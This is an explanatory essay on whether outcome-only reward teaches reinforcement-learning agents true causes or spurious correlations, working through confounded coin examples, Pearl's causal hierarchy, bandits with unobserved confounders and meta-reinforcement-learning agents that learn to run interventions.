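# Does Outcome-Only Reward Teach a Policy True Causes or Spurious Links? Learning Under Confounding

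## What does it mean for a policy to rely on a spurious causal link?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to get more reward in future. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions from what it observes. *A Survey on Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Zeng, Cai and colleagues, 2023) defines a policy as a mapping from states to actions. Often the reward depends only on the final result, such as whether a patient recovers or whether an answer matches the key. An outcome-only reward like this is the same whether the agent has learned what causes success or only something that accompanies it.

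Two things can be correlated without either affecting the other. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) describes a doctor who gives expensive treatments to very ill patients and cheap ones to patients with good chances of recovery. Suppose both treatments work equally well. The records will still show better results for the cheap treatment, because the patients' initial health affects both which treatment they receive and whether they recover. Health is a confounder in this example, meaning a common cause that makes two variables correlate. (Zeng and colleagues use the word only for unobserved common causes. Kaddour and colleagues also apply it to observed ones, and this wider sense is more convenient when only some learners can observe the common cause.) A learner that concludes from the records that the cheap treatment causes the better results has learned a spurious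 link, because it treats a correlation that comes from a confounder as causal.

### Equations, graphs and interventions

To pin down what such a learner has got wrong, one needs a description of the world that keeps causing apart from accompanying. The usual choice is the structural causal model (SCM), a set of equations that each compute one variable from its direct causes and a random noise term. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, write each equation as

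$$v_i \leftarrow f_i(pa_i, u_i)$$

where $pa_i$ stands for the direct causes, or parents, of the variable and $u_i$ for the noise. The arrow is an assignment and works in one direction only: a change on the right changes the left, never the reverse. A causal graph is a drawing of the same model, with a node for each variable and an arrow (an edge) from each direct cause to its effect. It drops the numbers and keeps only which variable affects which.

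An intervention, written do(X=x), sets X to x from outside. In the model, this means replacing X's equation with the constant x and leaving every other equation unchanged. Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Reinforcement Learning*, call this a hard intervention and distinguish it from a soft one, which changes how X is determined but keeps some of its dependence on its causes.

The observational distribution P(Y|X=x) describes Y in the cases where X happened to be x. The interventional distribution P(Y|do(X=x)) describes how Y would be distributed if somebody set X to x in every case. Kaddour and colleagues illustrate the difference with an espresso machine. The reading on its built-in barometer is a good guide to the pressure in the boiler, but breaking the barometer and forcing it to read zero doesn't change the pressure.

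In *Epistemic Regret Minimization*, Chang and Geng (2026) count an agent's action on a variable X as an intervention only if the agent's control signal sets X independently of its usual causes and noise. A doctor who chooses a treatment after examining the patient does not meet this condition, because the patient's health still determines the treatment. Choosing the treatment by coin toss does meet it, which is why randomised trials reveal causal effects.

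### Two worlds with the same records

A small example with three binary variables illustrates most of the argument. C is a fair coin. X equals C with probability 0.9, and Y equals C with probability 0.8, with independent noise. X does not affect Y. C can stand for a patient's underlying health, X for the cheap treatment and Y for recovery.

Suppose that X happens to be 1. Since C is fair and X copies it nine times in ten, C is then 1 with probability 0.9, and Y follows from C:

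$$P(Y{=}1 \mid X{=}1) = 0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74$$

$$P(Y{=}1 \mid X{=}0) = 0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.26$$

Now suppose that somebody sets X to 1. The intervention deletes the equation that tied X to C, so the value of X no longer carries any information about C, and C goes back to being a fair coin:

$$P(Y{=}1 \mid do(X{=}1)) = 0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.5$$

Setting X to 0 gives 0.5 as well. The whole difference of 0.48 between the two observational figures is the work of C.

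In a twin world without C, X is a fair coin and Y equals X with probability 0.74. The pair (X, Y) is (1,1) with probability 0.37, (0,0) with probability 0.37, and each of the two mismatches with probability 0.13, exactly as in the confounded world. Someone who has only records of X and Y cannot tell the two worlds apart, however many records they have. But in the twin world, do(X=1) yields Y=1 with probability 0.74.

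This result does not depend on a careful choice of numbers. Bareinboim and colleagues prove in their Causal Hierarchy Theorem that observational data alone leave interventional questions open for almost all SCMs, meaning that the exceptions form a set of measure zero. Someone who also knows part of the causal graph can sometimes compute an interventional distribution from observational data, which is called identification.

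### Seeing, doing and imagining

The theorem takes its name from a classification by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who sorted causal questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactuals. An associational question concerns how likely Y is, given that X is observed to be 1. An interventional question concerns how likely Y would be if someone set X to 1. A counterfactual question concerns what Y would have been had X been 0, given that X and Y were both in fact 1. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) distinguishes the last two partly by their direction in time, since interventional questions typically concern future outcomes, while counterfactual questions concern events that have already occurred.

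Kaddour and colleagues answer a counterfactual question from a known SCM in three steps. They infer the noise terms from what actually happened, replace the equation for the variable they imagine changing, and recompute the outcome. For a record with X=1 and Y=1 in the confounded world, C was almost certainly 1 (the probability is 0.72/0.74, or about 0.97). Whatever C was, Y would still have been 1 had X been 0, because X does not occur in the equation for Y.

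In the twin world, the answer depends on how we model the noise. If a single noise term decides whether Y copies X or reverses it, we can infer from the record that Y copied X on this occasion, so Y would have been 0. If Y instead has two separate noise terms, one that fixes its value for X=1 and another for X=0, Y would still have been 1 with probability 0.26. Both versions give the same probabilities for every observation and every experiment, so even a perfect experiment can't settle the counterfactual.

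| Question | Confounded world | Twin world |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of Y=1 when X happens to be 1 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Probability of Y=1 when X happens to be 0 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Probability of Y=1 when someone sets X to 1 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Probability of Y=1 when someone sets X to 0 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| After X=1 and Y=1, probability that Y would have been 1 had X been 0 | 1 | 0 or 0.26, depending on the noise |

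The coin example, where the true effect is zero, is the simplest case, but a worse one arises when the treatment is harmful. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a drug that lowers survival on average. A quarter of the population has a natural resistance to a disease. Resistant people nearly always have hypertension, and physicians prescribe the drug mostly to people with hypertension. Of those who take the drug, 74% survive, against 32% of those who do not. Yet if everyone took the drug, 25% would survive, and if nobody took it, 40% would. The drug helps resistant patients and hurts the rest, and it looks effective in the records because physicians gave it mainly to the resistant. A policy of treating everyone based on the records would therefore harm patients on average, whereas in the coin example it would only waste the treatment.

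The counterfactual level of the same model shows that the physicians were choosing well, which neither the 74% nor the 25% reveals. Only about 2% of the untreated patients who died would have lived with the drug, and treatment would have killed about nine in ten of the untreated patients who survived.

### Where a false link can sit

The claim that a system learned the wrong causal structure can mean that an explicit graph contains a false edge, that a policy's actions depend on the wrong input, or that written reasoning cites a false cause. Researchers measure these in different ways, and a result about one does not apply to the others without further evidence.

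Some systems store a causal graph as an inspectable data structure. In Chang and Geng's design, each edge has a confidence weight between 0 and 1, so the natural measure of a false link is the weight on the false edge. They ran a simulation of 500 episodes in which, as with the coins, C causes both X and Y, and X does not affect Y. The learner that received only outcome reward ended with a weight of 0.99 on the edge from X to Y. This measurement is possible only because the simulated learner keeps an explicit estimate for that edge. An ordinary neural network policy has no list of edges to read, and Chang and Geng did not train a language model end to end in this way.

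If a policy has no causal graph, we can judge what it relies on by its behaviour. Suppose an agent observes X, guesses Y and earns one point for a correct guess. The policy "guess whatever X is" earns 0.74 points per round on average. Its reliance on X is the degree to which its guesses change when an experimenter changes X and holds every other input fixed. For this policy, every such change flips the guess.

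Kaddour and colleagues present a general measure of one variable's causal influence on another, due to Janzing and co-workers. To apply it to a model, one removes the edge from the input to the output and computes how far the output's distribution moves, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If removing the edge amounts to replacing the policy's input X with a fresh fair coin flip, the policy that always guesses X scores 1 bit, one that follows X 74% of the time scores about 0.17 bits, and one that ignores X scores zero.

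Reliance can also vary with what else the agent sees. A policy that guesses C whenever C is visible and falls back on X otherwise will show no reliance on X when tested with C visible, and complete reliance when tested with C hidden. An experimenter who always leaves C visible would miss the policy's reliance on X.

An easier test is to change the environment and measure the reward. Suppose X used to match C with probability 0.9 and now matches it with probability 0.1. This is a distribution shift and, in Deng and colleagues' terms, a soft intervention on X. The policy that guesses X drops from 0.74 points to 0.26, worse than chance, while a policy that guesses C stays at 0.80. Kaddour and colleagues describe a real case of the same pattern in image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Birds in those photographs often appear with trees and boughs, and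 the classifiers are more likely to misclassify the same object against another background.

The reward test is less precise than intervening directly on the input, and it can err in both directions. If the shift makes Y so noisy that it no longer tracks C, every policy's reward falls to 0.5, including that of the policy that uses C. If the shift preserves the link between C and X, the policy that guesses X loses no reward and looks sound. Training reward is even less informative. *Trivium* (2026) claims that an outcome-only learner can reduce its training regret (the reward it forgoes compared with the best available policy) to zero and still spend long stretches of deployment acting on a wrong causal model. The coin example supports the first half of this claim. For an agent that cannot see C, guessing X is the best available policy in both worlds, so its regret is zero whichever world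 it believes it is in.

When a language model writes out its reasoning, researchers can code the trace for causal mistakes. In *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave models complete SCMs with ten binary variables and asked for probabilities at each of Pearl's three levels. Another language model, o4-mini, then read 80 traces per level and flagged two kinds of error: misuse of a probability formula, and false assumptions such as treating an intervention as an observation. The first author coded some traces by hand and agreed with o4-mini on 25 of 30 error judgements, so the flags are reliable enough to compare models only when the differences are large.

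Chang and Geng reconstruct a graph from a trace. Their extraction recovers 82% of the edges it should find, and 91% of the edges it reports are correct. About one reported edge in eleven is therefore an error introduced by the extraction, which matters when the goal is to find a single false edge.

### One without the others

The coin example makes it easy to build learners with the false link in only one place, and the table gives three. All earn the same point for a correct guess. The final column shows their average reward before and after the shift, which lowers the probability that X matches C from 0.9 to 0.1.

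| Learner | Confidence that X causes Y | Guess follows X? | Cause cited in its reasoning | Reward before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stores a false edge, but sees C and guesses C | 0.99 | No | C | 0.80, 0.80 |
| Stores the true graph, but sees only X and guesses X | 0 | Yes | C | 0.74, 0.26 |
| Stores the true graph and guesses C, but writes that X raises Y | 0 | No | X | 0.80, 0.80 |

The learner with the false edge would pass every behavioural test in the table, although inspecting its graph would reveal the error. Chang and Geng found a similar gap between graph and behaviour when they required language models to write out a causal graph before answering. The models complied at least 99% of the time. Some gained a few percentage points of accuracy, but GPT-3.5 Turbo lost 11.7 points, and Chang and Geng conclude that it produced the graph mechanically without using it. The drop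 in accuracy is only indirect evidence for this. A direct test would be to edit the graph mid-answer and check whether the conclusion changed.

A test of reliance would flag the learner that guesses X, even though it has made no causal mistake. It knows that C drives both variables, but it cannot see C, and X is the best evidence it has. Kaddour and colleagues call reliance on spurious associations "a feature, not a bug", since ignoring a useful predictor would be wasteful unless the designers had told the model to avoid it. The drop from 0.74 to 0.26 is a real loss, and a designer who expects the shift has good reason to prevent it. But the loss comes from a change in the world that the learner could not have predicted, and a learner with true causal beliefs would lose just as much as one with false beliefs.

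The learner with the false explanation is possible because a written trace need not match the computation that produced the action. Chang and Geng acknowledge that their method audits the reasoning a model exposes, without guaranteeing that this reasoning is faithful to the model's internal computation. The opposite mismatch can also occur, where a model writes about C but its answer changes with X, and only an intervention on the input would detect it.

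Chang and Geng define spurious success as a correct outcome from an incorrect causal model. If a model asked for P(Y=1|do(X=1)) wrongly treats the intervention as an observation, it answers 0.74 in both the confounded world and the twin world. An answer check rejects that answer in the confounded world, where the truth is 0.5, but rewards it in the twin world, where 0.74 is correct.

Lu and colleagues found that errors in the traces were closely associated with wrong final answers. Their set-up favours this association, because their answer check accepts errors of at most about 0.01 and their main analysis excludes problems where the observation or intervention doesn't measurably change the answer. But when the variable under intervention has no causes in the graph, observing it and setting it give the same answer, so a model that confuses the two still gets full marks.

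A task in which the agent can set X would distinguish a causal mistake from the sensible use of a clue. In this task, the agent can give up 0.1 points to set X to 1, and it earns one point whenever Y is 1. An agent that believes X causes Y expects setting X to raise its chance of success from 0.5 to 0.74, so it gives up the points. An agent that knows about C keeps them, because setting X in the confounded world does not change the chance that Y is 1. This task rewards only the outcome, as does the task in which the agent observes X but cannot set it. However, an agent that sets X at random collects data from P(Y|do(X)), which differs between the two worlds.

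## When does an outcome reward carry causal information?

In the confounded world of the coin example, a learner that earns a point whenever Y is 1 may come to value X=1 at 0.74 or at 0.5, depending on who set X in the rounds it learned from. The reward is the same in both cases.

### Three learners and one hidden coin

None of the three learners below observes C. As before, X matches C with probability 0.9 when nobody interferes, Y matches C with probability 0.8, and X has no effect on Y.

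The first learner reads logs of rounds in which other people set X. Those people could see C and set X to match it nine times in ten. Each row records X and whether the round earned a point. The rows with X=1 average 0.74 points and the rows with X=0 average 0.26, so the learner sets X to 1 in every round and earns an average of 0.5 points.

The second learner earns points by the same rule but sets X itself by tossing a coin independent of C. Both averages then approach the interventional value of 0.5. After only 100 rounds with each value of X, the standard error of the difference between the averages is about 0.07, so a true gap of 0.48 would be unmistakable.

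The third learner is the guesser from earlier, which sees X but cannot change it. It rightly guesses that Y equals X and earns an average of 0.74 points a round. Its reward carries causal information about the effect of its guess, but not about whether X affects Y. When X is 1, switching the guess from 0 to 1 raises the chance of a point from 0.26 to 0.74.

| Learner | Who sets X | Chance of Y=1 it finds at X=1 | Chance of Y=1 it finds at X=0 | What the figures are good for |
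|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads logs | Other people, who follow C | 0.74 | 0.26 | Predicting Y from X |
| Sets X by coin toss | The learner | 0.50 | 0.50 | Choosing X |
| Sees X and guesses Y | The usual process, which follows C | 0.74 | 0.26 | Predicting Y from X |

The first and third learners hold the same figures. The first goes wrong only because it uses a prediction to choose an action.

When the first learner starts to act and learn from its own rounds, it may correct only one of its two estimates. Suppose that setting X to 1 subtracts 0.1 points from the reward and setting it to 0 subtracts nothing. From the logs, the learner expects 0.64 from X=1 after the deduction and 0.26 from X=0, so it chooses X=1. With experience, its estimate for X=1 gradually falls to 0.4, which is still higher than 0.26. Unless it sometimes explores by trying X=0, it never discovers that X=0 also leads to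 Y=1 half the time, and it keeps losing 0.1 points a round unnecessarily.

### The independence condition

The three cases follow from one condition. Let A be the action, H everything the learner records before acting, and U the unrecorded causes of the outcome. Among the recorded cases with history h and action a, the chance of success is

$$P(Y{=}1 \mid h, a) = \sum_u P(Y{=}1 \mid h, a, u)\, P(u \mid h, a)$$

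If somebody imposes the action from outside, the unrecorded causes keep the distribution they had before it:

$$P(Y{=}1 \mid h, do(a)) = \sum_u P(Y{=}1 \mid h, a, u)\, P(u \mid h)$$

The formulas differ only in the weights on u. For the first learner, U is C and H is empty. The case C=1 has weight 0.9 among the logged rows with X=1, which gives 0.74, and weight 0.5 under an intervention, which gives 0.5. The weights agree whenever A is independent of U given H. So, barring numerical coincidences, an action counts as an intervention only if its choice is independent of the confounder given what the learner records.

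This is weaker than Chang and Geng's requirement that the agent set X independently of all its usual causes. The choice may depend on C as long as C is in the record. If the first learner's log had a column for C, the success rate would be 0.8 for both values of X in the rows with C=1, and 0.2 for both in the rows with C=0. The false link would disappear even though nobody randomized X. But the comparison needs rows with both values of X at each value of C. If the people in the logs had always followed C, there would be no row with C=1 and X=0, and the learner could not compare the two choices in the same circumstances.

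Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, call a closely related condition "no unmeasured confounder". It requires that the learner's history contain every modelled variable that influenced the action, and that the remaining noise in the action be independent of the noise in everything else. They illustrate it with a two-stage medical treatment in which each decision depends on the patient's state at that stage. Even though the physicians behaved identically in both cases, the condition holds for a learner whose policy takes those states into account and fails for one whose policy ignores them, so whether the log is misleading can depend on the learner's policy.

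In their treatment example, where the condition holds, a standard method of reweighting the records estimated the value of one treatment plan at 0.6757, which is its true value in the model. In another of their examples, where a hidden cause affects both action and reward, the same method estimated an action's value at 0 when its true value was 0.4.

Independence can also fail partially. Suppose the second learner tosses its coin in only half the rounds and follows C out of habit in the others, without recording which rounds are which. X then matches C with probability 0.7. The learner finds success rates of 0.62 and 0.38 for the two values of X, a false effect of 0.24, which is half the one in the logs. More generally, if X matches C with probability q, the false effect is 0.6(2q − 1). A learner that recorded which rounds used the coin could discard the others and find a success rate of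 0.5 for both values of X.

### Why acting for oneself seems to be enough

In on-policy reinforcement learning, an agent learns from actions that its current policy chooses. The second learner's success suggests that such an agent is immune to confounding. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (Schulte and Poupart, 2024) supports this with a formal argument that the conditional probabilities an agent estimates while interacting with its environment are already causal.

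They argue that an agent that learns by acting has the same observations when it gathers data as when it later applies what it has learned. Its actions depend only on those observations and any random choice of its own. Once we condition on the observations, nothing hidden can influence both the action and the reward, so the observational and interventional probabilities are equal. The argument also applies to an agent that reuses stored experience from its own earlier policies, and to one that occasionally acts at random to explore.

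They illustrate it with a sport such as hockey. A player near the goal shoots if and only if they are healthy, and a shot scores if the player is healthy and the goalkeeper is not. Each is healthy with probability one half. A healthy player near the goal who learns from their own shots sees half of them score, and the same fraction would score if someone ordered the player to shoot. A coach who studies match data without knowing the player's health also sees half the shots score. But if the coach told every player near the goal to shoot, only a quarter of the shots would score, because half of those players would be unhealthy.

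Bareinboim and colleagues reach the same conclusion in their tutorial by a different route. When an agent deploys a policy, it replaces the process that previously set the action with a rule that depends only on recorded inputs, so "no unmeasured confounder" holds automatically. The statistician Ronald Fisher used randomisation to the same end in agriculture. Farmers tended to apply pesticides to their best land, which made the pesticides look more effective than they were, so he assigned the treatment to plots at random.

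Deng and colleagues are more cautious, writing only that agents can "sometimes" estimate causal effects directly. They see the main risk of spurious correlations in offline learning (learning from a fixed dataset without acting) and in environments the agent only partly observes.

### Where the protection ends

The formal results concern the effect of the agent's action given what it observes, not whether the observations themselves cause the reward. The third learner's guess satisfies the independence condition, but its policy still relies on X, which is linked to success only through a hidden cause. An on-policy agent can therefore learn the correct value of every action and still depend on a confounded state variable.

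The guarantee doesn't cover logged data when the people who acted knew something the log omits, as the coach did. Demonstrations have the same weakness. Schulte and Poupart adapt an example in which a car learns to drive from drone recordings of other drivers. The drivers react to the tail light of the car ahead, but the recordings contain only positions and speeds. Drivers brake most often when the car ahead is slowing down, so the recordings can make braking look more dangerous than it is.

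Schulte and Poupart argue that demonstrations are safe if the learner sees everything the demonstrator saw. Their example is the first phase of training for AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, which used a dataset of games by Go masters. The whole board is visible in Go. The argument is convincing for predicting the board after a move, but less convincing if the learner credits each recorded move with the final result of the game. Strong players choose different moves from weak ones, and they also play the rest of the game better. The board doesn't show how strong a player is, so a move that strong players favour would look better than it is.

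The remaining case is an agent that chooses its own actions but doesn't record something that influences them. Schulte and Poupart exclude this case by assuming that an agent is "transparent to itself" and so knows the causes of its own actions. The assumption is reasonable for a program that computes its action from stored inputs and a random number generator, but it fails if a human operator sometimes overrides the program and nobody logs the override. It is often false for people, who may not know why they chose one option over another.

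### The bandit with unobserved confounders

Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015) studied this last case with an imaginary casino in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*. In a bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine, an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs and tries to win as much as possible.

The casino has two new machines. Half the gamblers are drunk and, independently, the machines blink half the time. Sober gamblers go to machine 1 when the machines aren't blinking and machine 2 when they are. Drunk gamblers do the opposite. The gamblers don't know that either factor influences them, but the casino has studied their habits, and its machines can detect whether a player is drunk. The casino sets the chance of winning as follows.

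| | Sober, no blinking | Sober, blinking | Drunk, no blinking | Drunk, blinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Machine 2 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Gambler's natural choice | Machine 1 | Machine 2 | Machine 2 | Machine 1 |

The four situations are equally likely. Gamblers who follow their inclination win 10% of the time when sober and 20% when drunk, so they win 15% of the time overall. This rate is the same for both machines, so the records of ordinary play give no reason to think one is better.

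The law requires the machines to pay out at least 30% of the time. Government inspectors recruit gamblers from the floor and pay each of them to play a machine chosen at random. The average payout rate is 0.30 for both machine 1 (first row of the table) and machine 2 (second row). The casino therefore passes the inspection, even though its machines pay out only 15% of the time in ordinary play.

A gambler who notices which machine they are about to play, and then plays the other one, wins with probability 0.50 when sober and 0.40 when drunk, or 45% of the time overall. Even someone who could observe both the drinking and the blinking could not do better, because in every column of the table the machine the gambler would have avoided pays more.

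| How the gambler chooses | Machine 1 | Machine 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Follows their inclination | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Plays a machine chosen at random | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Goes against their inclination | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl ran four standard bandit algorithms on this casino in simulation. None did better than chance at picking the machine that would pay more in the current situation. The algorithms chose machines without regard to the gambler's inclination, so their choices were independent of drinking and blinking, and they learned the correct average effect of playing either machine, 0.30. But because this average is the same for both machines, it gives no reason to prefer one.

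### What randomised data leave out

The inspectors' figure averages over two groups of gamblers. Write X′ for the machine that a gambler is about to play, and Y with the subscript M1 for the result that the gambler would get on machine 1. Then

$$P(Y{=}1 \mid do(M1)) = P(X'{=}M1)\,P(Y_{M1}{=}1 \mid X'{=}M1) + P(X'{=}M2)\,P(Y_{M1}{=}1 \mid X'{=}M2)$$

$$0.30 = 0.5 \times 0.15 + 0.5 \times 0.45$$

Someone who randomises the machine and records only the machine and the result can learn the left-hand side but not the two terms on the right, because random assignment discards the gambler's inclination unless it is recorded first. An honest casino that paid 0.30 on every play, whatever the gambler's state, would produce identical randomised data, but gamblers there would gain nothing by going against their inclination. Similarly, the coach's figure of one quarter in the hockey example is the average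 of players who would have shot anyway, who score half the time, and players who would have held back, who never score.

Records of ordinary play supply one of the missing terms. A gambler who is about to play machine 1 and does so is simply an ordinary customer at machine 1, so the 0.15 can come straight from the casino floor. With two machines, the other term then follows by subtraction:

$$\frac{0.30 - 0.5 \times 0.15}{0.5} = 0.45$$

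The two datasets identify the better strategy only when combined. The subtraction stops working with a third machine, because the randomised payoff of machine 1 is then an average over three groups. Ordinary play gives the payoff for only one of these groups, and a single equation cannot determine the other two. Bareinboim and colleagues note in the tutorial that, without further assumptions, no combination of passive observation and ordinary experiments yields these values in general.

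The reliable way to obtain the payoffs for each intention is to stop each gambler just before they play, record which machine they intended to use, and only then assign a machine at random. This gives a separate payoff for every pair of intended and assigned machines. The resulting rule, which Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl call the regret decision criterion, is to play the machine with the highest payoff for gamblers with the same intention.

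Once the inclination is recorded, the final choice depends only on recorded information and a coin toss, so it meets the independence condition, as did the inspectors' random assignment. Both procedures yield true causal effects, but the inspectors averaged over groups for which different machines are better.

The simulations give an idea of how much each piece of information helps. Regret was the winnings lost over 1,000 plays compared with a player who knows about the drinking and blinking. All three algorithms were versions of Thompson sampling, which chooses options in proportion to how likely they are to be the best.

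| Version of Thompson sampling | Regret in the casino | Regret in a second casino |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the inclination | 150.47 | 83.56 |
| Treats the inclination as an extra input | 11.03 | 13.39 |
| Also uses records of ordinary play | 0.94 | 4.71 |

The first figure is close to what the payoff table implies, since a player who wins 30% of the time instead of 45% wins about 150 fewer times in 1,000 plays. Using the inclination as an input removes more than 90% of that loss. The last version does even better, but it starts with the payoffs for following one's inclination, while the version in the middle row has to learn them, so at least part of the last version's advantage comes from having more data.

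In the second casino, customers who choose machine 1 win 40% of the time and those who choose machine 2 win only 15%. Under random assignment, however, machine 2 is slightly better, at 37.5% against 35%. A learner that relies on logs of ordinary play would choose machine 1, and one that runs the experiment would choose machine 2. Both would do worse than a gambler who wins 45% of the time by playing the machine they are not inclined to choose.

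An experiment can reveal a counterfactual such as what a gambler heading for machine 1 would have won on machine 2, because the question arises before any outcome exists and the experimenter can still send the gambler to the other machine. In the coin example, even a perfect experiment could not settle what Y would have been had X been different, because that question took the outcome as known. Schulte and Poupart call questions like the gambler's "what-if" queries and those that condition on the outcome "hindsight" queries. They show that an agent that observes all the causes of its actions can answer what-if queries from ordinary conditional probabilities, while hindsight queries need a causal model.

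Once the inclination is an ordinary input, little about the learning is specifically causal. The problem resembles a standard contextual bandit, in which the agent sees some information before each choice. The middle row of the table is an ordinary algorithm with one more input, and the tutorial converts the sequential version into a standard decision process by adding the intended action to the state. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl resist the comparison with contextual bandits because not every variable is legitimate to condition on, and deciding which are requires knowledge of how the data arise. The inclination qualifies because it forms before the final choice and reflects the confounder. Causal analysis is needed to recognise that the inclination is worth recording.

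The tutorial also proves that the best policy that can use the intended action is never worse than the best policy that ignores it, because the first can ignore it too. The two are equally good when no hidden cause affects both the intention and the outcome. A program that forms its preferences entirely from recorded inputs therefore gains nothing by consulting those preferences. A gain is more likely when a person proposes an action and a program makes the final decision. In the tutorial's example, a system manages a shop's stock and sees the current stock level and whether the manager intends to reorder. Hidden factors affect both the manager's decision and the reward. The system receives a reward of 0.9 per step when it does the opposite of what the manager intended and 0.1 when it does the same.

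## Can agents trained only on reward learn to infer causes?

In the casino and the coin game, the rules stayed the same from round to round, so a learner could find the best action without learning why it was best. Suppose a coin toss before each game decides whether the agent plays in the confounded world, where C drives both X and Y, or in the twin world, where X affects Y. As before, the agent can give up 0.1 points to set X to 1, and it earns one point whenever Y is 1. An agent that never sets X averages 0.5 points. An agent that always sets X averages 0.64 in the twin world and 0.4 in the confounded world, or 0.52 overall. An agent that knows which world it is in sets X only in the twin world and averages 0.57.

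Causal knowledge is therefore worth 0.05 points a game here, although the reward still depends only on the outcome. The agent needs practice rounds before each game to acquire this knowledge. It has to set X itself in those rounds, because just watching X and Y yields the same records in both worlds.

### Learning at two speeds

Meta-reinforcement learning trains agents for situations like this one. The agent is usually a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence step by step and updates an internal state with each input. It plays many short episodes, each with a different task. The training algorithm gradually adjusts the network's weights to increase reward, so the weights come to encode whatever helps across tasks. Within an episode, the internal state can hold what the agent has learned about the current task. The network's inputs include its own previous action and reward,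 so the state can keep track of what the agent did and what followed.

After training, the experimenters freeze the weights and present new tasks, so whatever the agent learns about a new task must be in its internal state. In the coin game, the weights would encode a procedure (set X a few times, compare the results, decide whether to pay), and the internal state would hold the results from the current world.

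Transformers, the networks behind most language models, can also do this. *RL + Transformer = A General-Purpose Problem Solver* (2025) describes earlier work in which transformers trained this way matched and sometimes outperformed older meta-reinforcement learning methods, and handled tasks slightly outside their training range.

### A quiz about interventions

In *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning*, Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues (2019) gave a recurrent network a different causal graph in each episode. They put five variables in a fixed order and let each affect only later ones, which rules out cycles. For each of the ten pairs, they drew an edge weight of −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, which allows 3¹⁰ = 59,049 graphs. Each variable was the weighted sum of its parents plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. They hid one parentless variable from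 the agent, so it could act as a hidden confounder.

The researchers held out 12 random graphs for testing, along with every graph that differs from one of these only in its labels, for a total of 408 graphs. The agent therefore never trained on a test graph or a relabelled version of one.

An episode has five steps. The first four are the information phase, and in each the agent picks one of the four visible variables and sees a value for all four. The fifth step is the quiz, in which the environment sets a random visible variable to −5 and tells the agent which one. The agent then picks a variable and receives its value as the reward. The only other reward signal is a 10-point penalty for using an action in the wrong phase, so nothing in the reward refers to the graph.

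Picking a variable at random earns −1.25 on average, because one variable in four is at −5 and the others average zero. Avoiding the variable at −5 earns about zero. An agent without memory learned only to do this, and it averaged 0.08. To earn more, an agent must predict how the intervention changes the other variables.

Three kinds of agent took this quiz after seeing different data in the information phase. Observational agents saw ordinary samples no matter which variable they picked. Conditional agents saw samples in which the variable they picked happened to be 5. Interventional agents set the variable they picked to 5 and saw the result.

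Suppose, for example, that the hidden variable H raises A and lowers B and D, A and B each lower D, and E is unconnected. Every edge weight is 1 or −1. If B happens to be −5, the best guess is that H accounts for half the deviation and noise for the other half, so H is about 2.5. But if the environment sets B to −5, H stays near zero.

| Visible variable | Expected value when B happens to be −5 | Expected value when the environment sets B to −5 |
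|---|---|---|
| A | 2.5 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 5 |
| E | 0 | 0 |

An agent that relies on correlations would pick A and earn about zero, while picking D would have earned about 5. Dasgupta and colleagues programmed a baseline that makes this mistake but scores as well as any agent can by associative reasoning alone. It uses the exact joint distribution of the variables in each episode to pick the one with the highest expected value given that the quizzed variable equals −5.

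They trained eight copies of each agent and tested them on 1,632 episodes. The main comparisons were as follows.

| Agent | Compared with | Where it earned more | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | Best possible use of correlations | When the quizzed variable had a parent | 6 × 10⁻⁵ (all episodes) |
| Interventional | Conditional agent | When a hidden confounder affected the quizzed variable | 10⁻⁵ (0.06 over all episodes) |
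| Counterfactual | Interventional agent | When several variables tied for the highest average | 2 × 10⁻⁵ (all episodes) |

The conditional agent succeeded without interventions, even though the two coin worlds can't be told apart from any record of X and Y. A likely explanation is that Dasgupta and colleagues gave every variable in their graphs the same amount of noise. If A causes B with weight 1 and nothing else affects them, B is about 5 when A happens to be 5, but A is only about 2.5 when B happens to be 5. Over many episodes, the network could learn to infer the direction of an edge from this asymmetry. If edge weights and noise levels could both take any value, the records of two such variables would fit either direction equally well.

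A later workshop paper from the same group, *Meta-reinforcement learning of causal strategies* (Dasgupta, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2019), broke the results down further by whether there was confounding. The conditional agent beat the correlational baseline only when the quizzed variable's parents were unconfounded. The interventional agent scored close to the maximum with or without a hidden confounder.

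For the counterfactual agent's quiz, the environment reused the noise from the last practice step instead of drawing fresh noise, as it did for the other agents. The quiz therefore tested whether the agent could work out what would have happened at that step under a different intervention. The agent's whole advantage came from episodes in which several variables had the same expected value and the noise decided which was highest. Unlike in the coin example, a counterfactual question has a discoverable answer here, because the noise adds to each variable and the simulator reruns the same step and rewards the agent based on the result. An agent in the real world gets no second run, so its rewards could not train this skill directly.

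### How much causal reasoning does the quiz require?

In all the settings, agents that chose which variables to observe or set did better than agents whose choices were made at random by the environment. Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that their agents learned to design experiments. The improvement is real, but simply picking each variable once would produce much of it. Four random picks miss any given variable with probability (3/4)⁴, or about 32%, whereas picking each variable once always includes the one in the quiz.

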